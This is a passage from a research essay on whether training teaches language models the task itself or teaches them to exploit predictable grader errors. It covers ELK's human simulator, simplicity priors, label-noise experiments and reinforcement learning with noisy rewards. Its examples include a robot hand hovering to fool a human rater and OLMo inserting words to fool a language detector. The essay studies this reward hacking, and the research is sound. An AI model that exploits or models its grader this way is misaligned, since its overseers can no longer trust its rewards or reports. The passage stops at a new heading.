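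Hubinger assumes that both versions give every training answer correctly, so grader errors play no part and only simplicity separates them. If *C* is description length and *W* is the world model that both versions share, the honest version is at least as simple when

*C*(*f*⁺ | *W*) ≤ *C*(*f*⁻ | *W*).

Hubinger supposes that mimicry has a shorter description if the world model is not taken into account, because the honest embedding needs a complete mapping between the internal language and a natural one. But a world model that includes people has to contain a lot of information about how they use language, and the honest embedding can reuse it. He finds it very plausible that this is enough to remove mimicry's advantage, though it would not give honesty an advantage.

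He also gives two cases where the gap might remain. The world model might represent people neuron by neuron, in which case it would contain information about language, but the honest embedding would have no easy way to extract it. Or the world model might represent people at a higher level and include a procedure for turning thoughts into words, with all the mistakes that human biases produce. The simplest way to reuse that procedure is to copy it whole, so the "honest" embedding would repeat the mistakes and behave just like the mimic.

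A policy that has copied a rater's mistakes into its own reasoning would get the mistaken rewards, but it wouldn't choose answers by predicting what the grader will reward. If a new grader without those biases took over, and the prompt described it, the policy would keep making the old mistakes, just as the error-rule policy would, even though its mistakes came from a model of a person.

Hubinger's comparison also shows where the formula for the description length of grader tracking can go wrong. The formula adds *D* to the description length of the task, but in his setup the mimicry embedding replaces the honest one, so predicting the grader can have the shorter description even if the grader never makes a mistake. Which way of counting is right depends on whether a model of the grader already contains the right answer. A model of a person who knows the answer contains it, but a model of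 a test file usually doesn't contain a working patch, so the formula seems closer to the truth for coding tasks.

Christiano proposed a way to offset the extra description length of the honest version. The training setup first specifies a world model with the human left out, together with the honest embedding. It then adds a model of a human whose predicted answers agree with the honest answers on the training data. This requirement rules out most human models, so specifying one of the remaining models takes fewer bits. If all goes well, this saving offsets the bits that the honest embedding used for natural language.

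Hubinger finds several ways to satisfy requirements of this kind with a shorter description. In one, the setup leaves the entire world model blank and requires only that whatever fills it be logically consistent, which saves bits on the whole world model, not just on the human. A later version of the proposal requires agreement on every input that the simulated human ought to understand. The shortest solution is then a human who understands nothing, because the requirement never applies. Hubinger calls this "humans with rocks for brains" and thinks it is basically fatal to that approach.

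The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* draws the same contrast. It describes a contest for ways to get a model to report what it knows (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), and it calls the honest candidate a *direct translator* and the mimic a *human simulator*. The organizers tested the contest's 197 proposals against counterexamples, several of which assume that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. They made that assumption to look for worst cases, so the number of proposals it defeats is not evidence that simulating a human is simpler.

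One group of proposals would compress the model's internal state, in the hope of keeping enough information for honest answers but too little for simulating a person. But the best compression might use a human simulator. It could predict which possible worlds the person would consider and encode only the differences between them that affect the person's answers. This encoding discards whatever the person wouldn't understand, so it is shorter than any encoding that supports honest translation, and it copies the simulator's errors. The simplest version would have to go through every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't know whether a practical version exists. The center expects that, in practice, the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

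### Short programs and small circuits

A procedure that goes through every possible world takes very few bits to specify but an impossible amount of time to run. Description length counts only the bits. Christiano had already drawn a similar distinction in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, which compares two systems for labeling videos. One predicts what label a person would give, and the other connects videos and descriptions directly, roughly as a person's own brain does.

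The two systems agree on ordinary videos. They can disagree on a video showing only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts people might answer "apple", because a person might take the money. Christiano argues that a search for short programs would tend to find the system that predicts people, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the other one.

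This is because program length and circuit size measure computation differently. A short program can simulate a person for a long time because it can run the same rule a billion times in a loop. A Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations called gates, has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every step. Researchers use the word *prior* for a preference among programs or circuits. A program prior favors short programs, a circuit prior favors circuits with few gates, and a speed prior favors programs that run quickly. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly, uses a program prior.

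On each of the 10,000 tasks, a grader-tracking policy has to solve the problem and then work out what the tests will check, even though this second step makes no difference to the answer on 9,800 of them. For its second step, the error-rule policy only has to check whether the task concerns dates, and the task-plus-exceptions policy only has to look the task up. A circuit or speed prior therefore penalizes grader tracking for running its model of the grader as well as for describing it. The penalty is small if the grader is a program that compares an answer with a key, and large if it is a thoughtful human reviewer, who takes much more work to imitate.

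The honest policy doesn't always need less computation, though. As a model's understanding comes to exceed a person's, simulating the person may take less work than translating from the model's own, much larger picture of the world. In its original report on ELK, the Alignment Research Center also considered the opposite argument, that a direct translator can reuse conclusions the model has already reached, while a human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning. If the training questions are so hard that no simulator can do this perfectly, the translator gets more accuracy for the same computation. The center considered this argument fragile because it depends on the training questions being that hard.

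Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also model the grader partly in that text. Doing so makes the output longer instead of taking up more of the network, and the added length affects training only if the developer limits or penalizes it.

### Whether these measures apply to neural networks

Some critics reject the comparison because training doesn't search through programs or circuits of different lengths. The developer fixes the network's structure, size and running time in advance, and gradient descent only adjusts the network's weights in small steps. The stored list, the error rule and the grader model all have to fit into the same number of weights. These critics think program, circuit and speed priors are irrelevant, and that researchers should study how real networks generalize.

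Defenders of the simplicity arguments reply that these arguments are easy to restate for algorithms of a fixed size. They may be right, but they then need a measure of simplicity to replace length. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss one possibility, counting the weight settings that produce a given behavior. A simple behavior constrains few of the weights, so the rest can vary freely and exponentially many settings produce it. Randomly drawn weights would therefore produce simple behaviors far more often than complicated ones, even in a network of fixed size.

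Under this idea, a behavior that takes *b* bits to describe fills about 1 in 2ᵇ of the possible settings, so a policy whose description is 1,590 bits shorter fills 2¹⁵⁹⁰ times as many. Lucius, who proposed the idea, presents it as an oversimplified story for a talk. It requires a network that can roughly imitate a general-purpose computer with limited resources, with the weights as the program.

Dmitry objects that training improves weights in small steps rather than drawing them at random, so it can reach a solution only if a series of improvements leads there from its starting point. His example is the parity problem, in which the right output depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the learner isn't told which bits count. The rule is very short, and simple linear algebra can recover it from examples, yet networks struggle to learn it. Dmitry concludes that whether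 training can find a solution matters even more than whether the solution is simple, and Lucius agrees that this plays a very large part in what networks learn.

This objection seems to me to be the strongest reason not to read a prediction straight off the bit counts.

Each error rule earns extra reward by itself, so a network can learn a hundred of them one at a time. A single model of the grader might be shorter than all hundred rules together but unreachable through a series of small improvements. Pretraining could supply the missing steps. Dmitry notes that a network that already has suitable concepts of language and logic can solve parity by a more roundabout path. Similarly, a network that already reasons about tests may need only a small change to start using that reasoning.

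Yang and colleagues define description length for networks differently, by deriving the code from the training procedure. A two-part code has to round the weights to some chosen precision, and that choice affects the description length. A *prequential code* avoids the choice because it never sends the weights. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice sends the labels in blocks, encoding each block with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier ones. Bob retrains after every block, so by the end he has the labels and can reproduce the trained network.

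The *regret* is the length of this whole message minus the length the labels would have under the final network. Yang and colleagues prove that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. They measure that length by how probable the training procedure makes each outcome, which answers part of the critics' complaint. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of labeled images, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate whether arguments from simplicity hold for networks with far more weights than they need.

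On the date-range tasks, a learner that stores cases one by one would incur regret on every mis-graded task when it first appears. A learner that forms a rule would incur regret on the first few and almost none after that. A learner that models the grader would do better still, but only when a new kind of error appeared that it could foresee. With one faulty template, no new kind of error appears, so the regret could be the same whether the network had learned a fact about dates or about its grader.

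## What neural networks do with wrong labels

We can't tell from bit counts which solution training reaches, so this section looks at experiments in which researchers deliberately gave networks wrong answers. Most of these experiments use *supervised learning*, in which training adjusts a network's weights so that it predicts the label paired with each input. A wrong label stands in for a mistaken reward. Because the researchers know which labels are wrong, they can check whether the network learned them and whether it makes the same mistakes on new inputs.

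The basic experiments, from 2016 to 2020, showed that neural networks can memorize random labeling mistakes but tend to learn regular patterns first. These experiments used image classifiers far smaller than current language models. Mistakes that follow a rule are themselves a regular pattern, and later work with language models suggests that networks learn them easily.

### Three kinds of wrong label

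With *uniform* noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and the replacement is random. *Class-dependent* noise depends only on the true class. If a random 30% of cat pictures are labeled "object", no feature of a cat picture predicts whether its label is wrong. *Input-dependent* noise depends on features of the individual input, as when annotators misread sarcastic reviews. The faulty date-range template in the 10,000 coding tasks causes input-dependent errors, because the task can be used to predict where they occur.

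The four policies would respond to these errors as follows.

| Kind of error | Task-only | Task-plus-exceptions | Error-rule | Grader-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Leaves the wrong labels unlearned | Stores them one by one | Has no rule to learn | Has to store them too |
| Class-dependent | Leaves them unlearned | Stores them one by one | Gains only if the wrong label is the most common one in its class | Gains only under the same condition |
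| Input-dependent | Leaves them unlearned | Stores them one by one | Gives the wrong answer wherever the feature appears | Gives the wrong answer wherever it expects the same mistake |

Suppose class-dependent errors give 30% of cats the label "object". Calling every cat an object then matches the label 30% of the time, while calling every cat a cat matches it 70% of the time. The wrong rule matches more labels only when more than half of the cats are mislabeled.

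### Storing arbitrary labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 image collection with a random one. A standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would score with ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, although the researchers hadn't tuned any training settings for random labels.

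A million random labels from 1,000 classes contain about ten million bits, while the list of 200 exceptions in the coding example takes about 3,410 bits. A large model is therefore unlikely to lack the capacity to store the exceptions, but training might not repeat them often enough for it to do so. The image networks went through the same fixed labels many times before fitting them, whereas the SWE-Gym runs described earlier went through their tasks only two and a half times.

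Methods that discourage complicated solutions, such as *weight decay* (a penalty for large weights) and *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), didn't reliably prevent memorization either. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels, but other networks still fit them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this matters for arguments from simplicity, because networks that fit random labels this well aren't confined to simple rules, even in practice, yet they generalize well when the labels are correct. Any preference for simple rules must therefore lie in which of the many available solutions training reaches, and when.

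In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on images held back from training peaked before the network had fit its training set, then fell as it fit the wrong labels. The researchers also counted the images that a tiny change would push into another class, which indicates how intricate the boundaries between classes are. This count rose steeply as the network went from learning the real patterns to fitting the wrong labels.

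A network may therefore behave like a task-only policy if training stops early, but acquire exceptions if training continues. Dropout slowed the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. As the data set grew, the time needed to fit noise also increased much faster than the time needed to fit real examples, because each new real example mostly repeats a pattern the network has already learned.

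### Why a general rule can displace memorized answers

Networks trained on small arithmetic problems sometimes memorize all their training examples, score badly on new ones for a long time, and then improve to near-perfect accuracy on the new ones. Researchers call this *grokking*. Varma, Shah and colleagues (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, 2023) attribute it to competition between a *circuit*, or internal mechanism, that memorizes the examples and another that computes the answer. Both circuits give the right answers in training.

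Training with weight decay minimizes

(prediction loss) + (α/2)·‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the prediction loss by becoming more confident, but that usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it reaches a given level of confidence with small weights. Training then strengthens the more efficient circuit at the expense of the other.

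A memorizing circuit has to change with nearly every new example, so it needs larger weights as the data set grows. A circuit that computes the answer already handles the new examples, so its weights can stay the same size. At some critical data set size the two are equally efficient, and training favors memorization below that size and the general circuit above it. Grokking looks sudden because the general circuit also takes longer to learn, and the network relies on memorized answers in the meantime.

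This theory predicts behavior that nobody had reported before. Varma and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They let a network learn the rule from all the examples, then continued training on only some of them. When this subset was smaller than the critical size, accuracy on the other examples fell to near zero, and the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on sets near the critical size, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, apparently because neither circuit had become dominant.

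The critical size resembles the crossover in the bit counts, but it depends on the size of the weights, which actual training penalizes. By the same reasoning, more tasks from one faulty template should favor a rule about date ranges over stored cases. This is an extrapolation, because Varma and colleagues studied a choice between memorizing everything and learning the task, with no competing rule for errors. Their account also suggests that a model of the grader could replace a collection of error rules late in training, without any change in the training score, if it were more efficient than those rules but slower to learn.

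Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They also expect large models to contain many circuits with different speeds and efficiencies. A sharp switch between two circuits may happen only in small arithmetic problems.

### A rule and wrong answers in the same network

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) used a similar arithmetic task but corrupted part of the training data. In one setting, the network saw half of the possible sums, and 35% of those had random wrong answers. Without any explicit regularization, it learned the wrong answers and also got almost every unseen sum right. This closely matches the definition of a task-plus-exceptions policy.

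The network also stored the exceptions in different neurons from the rule. The weights of neurons that compute the sum follow a regular wave, so Doshi and colleagues could measure how wavelike each neuron was. When they removed the least wavelike neurons first, the network stopped giving the corrupted answers but stayed accurate on the rest. Removing the most wavelike neurons first left a network that could no longer apply the rule but still gave the corrupted answers.

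With enough weight decay or dropout, the network instead gave the correct answer to the corrupted training examples, so it scored about 65% on its own training labels and 100% on new sums. It first fit all the training labels, then dropped the memorized answers. It ended up as a task-only policy, although storing the exceptions would have raised its training accuracy by 35 points.

Here inductive bias outweighed the training score, which makes it more plausible that a task-only policy could persist despite a 2% loss of reward. But the errors were random, so no compact rule competed with the task. Modular addition also has an exact rule that a small network can represent perfectly, unlike most tasks that companies train on.

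### How much noise networks tolerate

Image networks can learn the right classes even when most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled examples and added randomly labeled ones. On MNIST, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right by chance one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for every clean one.

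Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with *K* classes and uniform noise, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the share of wrong labels stays below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the heaviest MNIST noise of about 89%.

Rolnick and colleagues then made the noise class-dependent by favoring particular wrong labels. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This fits the condition in the table, because below the threshold, always giving the favored wrong label would lower the score.

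### When wrong labels spread to new inputs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, report a result that doesn't follow from the table. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, then changed the label of a random 30% of the cats to "object", which made only 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a network until it reproduced every training label. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and treated the other animals normally, even though no label had identified which animals were cats.

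In a further test, the researchers mislabeled one class as another with a probability that they varied from 0 to 100%. A network that always gave the most likely label would never make this error when the probability was below 50% and would always make it when the probability was above 50%. The trained networks instead made the error at close to the rate in the training data. The same held when the researchers scrambled all ten classes at once, so that half of each class kept its label and the rest went to two other classes in fixed proportions.

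Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that a network that fits its training labels perfectly will reproduce the proportions of those labels within any group of inputs it could learn to recognize. A simpler kind of network that couldn't tell cats from dogs didn't reproduce the errors in the cat labels, and neither did the original network when they stopped its training early.

They prove a version of the conjecture for a *nearest-neighbor* classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. This classifier has no rule for the errors, but it repeats them on new inputs because a new cat often resembles a mislabeled one.

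This complicates the comparison among the four policies. A network that stores cases but matches them by resemblance could also drop the last day on new date-range tasks, and an experimenter might conclude that it had learned a rule. Mixing in tasks with correct tests would help distinguish the two. If 30% of the date-range tasks had faulty tests and nothing visible marked them, always dropping the last day would lose reward on the rest, while a network that copied similar cases might still drop it on about 30% of new tasks.

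### The exchange between Davis and Wentworth

Networks can learn to recognize digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every clean one, as long as the right label stays slightly more common than any wrong one. Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, asked why results like this don't suggest that biased human ratings are fairly harmless. By analogy, he wrote, biased ratings should cause a small loss of performance rather than a catastrophe. The usual answer is Yudkowsky's item 20, that raters' errors are regular and predictable, but Davis said he didn't properly understand how it applied.

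John Wentworth was replying to another commenter, who had called the results evidence against item 20. Suppose a researcher relabels 20% of the 1s in a set of digits as 7s. Wentworth expects the network to learn this pattern and give the label 7 a probability of about 20% when it sees a 1. A test of accuracy usually counts only the most probable label, so the score barely changes. It drops to about 50% when the two labels are equally common, and to nearly zero when most 1s are labeled 7. On this view, the flat part of the curve comes from counting only the most probable label and doesn't show that the network ignored the errors.

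The commenter objected that accuracy should then stay flat as long as the right label is the most common, but on ImageNet accuracy falls as noise increases. Limited data could explain the decline. Rolnick and colleagues held the number of clean examples fixed, and they argue that random labels roughly cancel out and leave only a weak signal to learn from. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

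Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments are harder to reconcile with Wentworth's threshold. They also recorded only the network's top choice, and the wrong label appeared on about 30% of new cats even though it was never the more common label for cats. So an error doesn't have to be in the majority to appear on new inputs, at least when a network has fit its training labels completely. This makes the threshold less general than Wentworth suggested, but it also weakens Davis's reassurance.

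Wentworth seems to be right on the narrower question of regular errors. Networks are robust to wrong labels only if the errors are inconsistent with one another, or at least outnumbered by correct labels. The tests from the faulty template all contain the same error, so on date-range tasks only the wrong answer earns reward.

The two then argued about what such a network has learned, partly in the voices of fictional characters. Davis thought that current language models mostly use human concepts to reason without reasoning about the human rater, since most of their abilities come from pretraining and later training changes them only a little. Wentworth replied that pretraining should make predictable rater errors easier to exploit. He pointed to a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments, that hovered between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. That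 policy exploited a predictable error, but it could have found the position by trial and error without representing the person watching.

### Errors made by people and by weaker models

Errors in real data rarely fall at random. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared artificial errors with mistakes by human annotators. They used tweets in which experts had given each word a grammatical label. Paid online workers had labeled the same words again, and their disagreements with the experts supplied realistic errors. They made up to 20% of the labels wrong and fine-tuned a pretrained language model on each version of the data.

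When the errors were uniform or class-dependent, the model's accuracy on a clean test set stayed high. When people made the errors, that accuracy fell steadily in the more difficult versions as the share of errors rose, while accuracy on a test set with the same kind of errors appeared to rise. A developer who had only the flawed test set would have seen an improvement while the model got worse at the task. Chong and colleagues attribute the decline to a correlation between human errors and the text, which gives a model misleading features to learn.

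Human errors were also harder to find. Chong and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model and then checking the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability first. Uniform and class-dependent errors stood out clearly, but the model often assigned human errors about the same probability as correct labels. A developer who looks for grader errors by checking surprising rewards would probably face the same problem and catch more of the random errors than the regular ones.

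*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of regularity more directly by making several sets of labels with the same error rate. Language models learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a smaller model's errors. In a simplified version, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a language model. The classifier ended up little better than its supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, but did much better when the same number of errors fell at random. So although networks learn patterns before exceptions, this doesn't protect them from learning a regular error.

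In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms its supervisor. They used models from the GPT-4 family as both students and supervisors. Students often agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was correct, so they were copying some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, despite having more capacity to copy them. When a student was much larger than its supervisor and was trained to predict human preferences, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the data once. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern for a simple network with plentiful data, which first corrects its teacher's labels but can get worse if trained too long. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear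 regression, a student inherits all of its teacher's error along the directions it learns and filters out noise in the others. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that two equally accurate supervisors can help the same student by different amounts, depending on which of their errors it picks up.

### No grader to reason about

An image classifier has no information about who labeled the pictures or what that person would accept. It can learn that some cats are labeled as objects, but it can't work out why, or predict a new kind of mistake from a description of the labeler. These experiments can help to distinguish a policy that has learned only the task from one that has also learned errors, and they show that a network can store individual errors or learn a rule for them. They don't show whether a policy has learned an error rule or is tracking the grader, because the classifier never has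 a chance to track the grader.

Wrong labels also reach the network whatever it answers, whereas a grader can reward only the answers that a policy actually gives.

Pretrained language models are closer to the case of interest, since they could in principle represent the person or model that produced the labels. Burns and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that their encouraging result for large students may not last, because although large models were poor at imitating the errors of small ones, a model more capable than people would probably be very good at imitating people. Even close agreement with a supervisor's errors wouldn't show how the student produces them. To find out, a researcher could describe a new supervisor to the student, as in the trial with a newly described grader.

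## How reinforcement learning turns a grader error into a learned behavior

A grader error affects what a policy learns only if the policy gives the answer that the grader wrongly rewards, the algorithm credits that answer, and the update strengthens something that affects later answers. Many errors don't meet all three conditions. Those that do tend to follow a regular pattern or reward behavior close to what the model already does.

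### Sampling the wrong answer

On the 200 mis-graded date-range tasks, the tests accept only lists without the last day. Suppose that the model, before training, leaves out that day by accident in one attempt out of a thousand. With eight attempts per task and ten passes through the data, it makes 80 attempts at each task. If its habits don't change in the meantime, the probability that at least one attempt earns the mistaken reward is

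1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 0.077.

The model earns a reward on only about 7.7% of these tasks, or 15 of the 200. On the other 185, it includes the last day in every attempt, so it always fails and never learns what would have passed. A task-plus-exceptions policy could then store only 15 exceptions, which would raise its score from 98% to 98.15%.

The result depends mostly on how often the model already makes the mistake. The table gives the expected number of tasks, out of 200, on which the grader rewards the mistake at least once. It covers ten passes and the two and a half passes in Zhang and colleagues' coding runs.

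| Probability of the wrong answer per attempt | 2.5 passes (20 attempts) | 10 passes (80 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | fewer than 1 | about 2 |
| 0.1% | about 4 | about 15 |
| 1% | about 36 | about 110 |
| 10% | about 176 | about 200 |

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label *active* if the policy can produce it and *inactive* if it can't. An active label steers the model toward the wrong answer, while an inactive one wastes attempts. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. Even common mistakes can take a while to appear. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a model gave the labeled wrong answer half the time on each of 400 mislabeled problems, eight attempts per problem would give only a 21% chance of producing every wrong answer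 at least once.

The figure of 15 tasks treats each task separately, which is right for stored exceptions but wrong for a rule. In a single pass, the model makes 1,600 attempts at the date-range tasks, so the chance that at least one of them drops the last day is about 80%. If the resulting update makes the model slightly more likely to drop the last day on *every* date-range task, the next pass will contain more such attempts, and the habit can grow. Because one such attempt can start a rule, while stored exceptions need one for each task, sampling favors the error-rule policy over the task-plus-exceptions policy, independently of which has the shorter description.

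### Assigning credit

The common form of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a share *m* of the attempts passes, each passing attempt has an advantage of about √((1 − *m*)/*m*) and each failing one about −√(*m*/(1 − *m*)). With one pass in eight, the pass gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. In an evenly split group, the values are +1 and −1. So when a mis-graded task finally pays out, the single passing attempt counts 2.65 times as much as a pass in an evenly split group. Without the division it would count 1.75 times as much.

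*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, notes that groups with identical rewards produce no update and are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. Some algorithms discard these groups.

Groups whose attempts all earn the same reward produce no update, which also limits how far training can move a policy toward tracking the grader. Once a model drops the last day on every date-range task, all eight attempts pass and the update disappears. A model whose rule covers all of the grader's errors has no more reward to gain, so reward no longer pushes it to replace that rule with a prediction of the tests. Weight decay might still do so if a circuit that predicts the tests were more efficient.

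The rewards also carry little information. A reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit on average, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. At a pass probability of 0.1%, it provides about 0.011 bits. The 16,000 attempts at the 200 mis-graded tasks yield about 180 bits in total, but specifying 200 wrong answers at ten bits each takes 2,000 bits. Supervised training would supply all 2,000 bits in a single pass, because each label contains the answer.

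These are averages, and most of the information comes from the rare passes. When the chance of passing is one in a thousand, a pass provides about ten bits, enough to pick out one answer among a thousand. The model can therefore memorize an exception quickly once it has tried it by chance, but reinforcement learning has almost no way to teach an exception that the model never tries.

A model can memorize a rewarded answer quickly when it already produces that answer from time to time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight math problems that the model could already solve in some attempts but not all. Each problem appeared eight times in every training step. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its maximum training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining,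 took 302. When each model reached that level, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, and Qwen had gained 29.7. A language model used to judge the reasoning often rated Llama's steps as not supporting its correct answers. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorized many of those answers.

### Experiments with noisy rewards

Random errors have the simplest theory. Suppose a grader rewards a wrong answer with probability *ρ*⁺ and rejects a right one with probability *ρ*⁻. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

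*J* = (1 − *ρ*⁻) − *ρ*⁺.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the grader as a noisy channel of this kind and adjust the updates for its two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also its end point. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, learning slows proportionally as *J* falls toward zero, drifts at zero, and goes backward below zero. Even when noise only slows learning, a fixed training budget can run out before the policy catches up, which makes the loss permanent.

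The theory has some support. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grader errors with regular ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems with a grader they had altered in known ways. No problem appeared twice, so memorizing exceptions could not raise reward, and anything the models learned from the errors had to be a rule. Moderate random noise only delayed learning. When the grader also accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every attempt passed by about step 50. Rewards then barely differed within each group of attempts, which left the models little to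 learn from, and true accuracy stopped improving.

False negatives did less lasting harm. In the most extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. OLMo could have learned this trick by trial and error just as well as by understanding its grader.

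Other experiments put the error in the answer key. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often, so the model could easily sample it. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose along nearly the same curve regardless of how much of the key was wrong, so Llama learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also used a model's own mistakes. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier data set were unsuitable, mostly because they were correct. They argue that this contamination explains much of the robustness to noisy data reported by others. After the cleanup, Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned 149% more reward when trained on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended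 to give. Training on the wrong answers left its accuracy on MATH-500 nine points lower than training on the correct ones. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but did worse when each had several.

That last result suggests that the model didn't learn a general habit of answering wrongly from errors specific to single questions. The errors seem to have narrowed the range of problems it could solve, and a model trained only to put its answer in the right format did at least as well.

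Yang and colleagues offer a reason why clean tasks can protect the mislabeled ones for a while. With half the labels wrong, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base at first rose about equally on clean and mislabeled problems, and only later did the mislabeled ones fall behind. Training on the clean problems had improved reasoning that both groups used. In the informal version of their theorem, the right answer on a mislabeled problem keeps gaining on the wrong one early in training as long as

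*γ*(1 − *ρ*)*G*_c > *ρG*_n.

Here *ρ* is the share of wrong labels, *γ* measures how much an update on a clean problem also helps the right answer on a mislabeled one, and *G*_c and *G*_n are the average sizes of the clean and noisy advantages. With 2% errors and equal advantages, *γ* only has to exceed about 0.02 for the condition to hold. But the condition ignores the way updates on mislabeled problems can reinforce one another, so it fits scattered errors much better than errors from a single faulty template used for 200 tasks.

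One remedy is to replace a suspect label with the model's own majority answer if that answer has been stable and increasingly common. *DE-Venus* (2026) reports gains from this method at every noise rate from 10% to 90%. But the method depends on the majority answer being correct. Once most attempts at a date-range task drop the last day, a majority vote would confirm the error.

| Study | Error in the reward | Models | Effect on accuracy |
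|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Random rejection of right answers or acceptance of wrong ones, at 20% or 50% | Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo3-7B | Slower learning, similar end point |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answer in the key, for up to 90% of problems | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | Mostly small losses up to 30%; Qwen kept its gains in math and science up to 70%; Llama got worse from 50% |
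| Yang and colleagues | Labels the model is unlikely to produce, for 10% to 50% of problems | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average on six math tests fell from 44.5% to 36.1% as the share rose |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers, for 10% to 100% of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 to 9.8 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes in 62% of 600 database-query tasks | Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters | 5.7 to 12.1 points below training on corrected tasks |

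Errors that occur naturally in tests may do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi) reports that false positives from leaky code tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks. The policy's rate of collecting false positives also didn't grow over 800 steps.

The experiments in the table include no reported trial in which the trained model finds out that its grader has changed. Gupta and Joshi recorded the type of error, the training setup and the effect on training for each of their 58 studies, but they have no category for whether a policy acts on beliefs about its grader. These studies show when errors cause damage and when models memorize them, but not whether a model that learned a regular error was following a habit or predicting the grader.

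### Gains from random rewards

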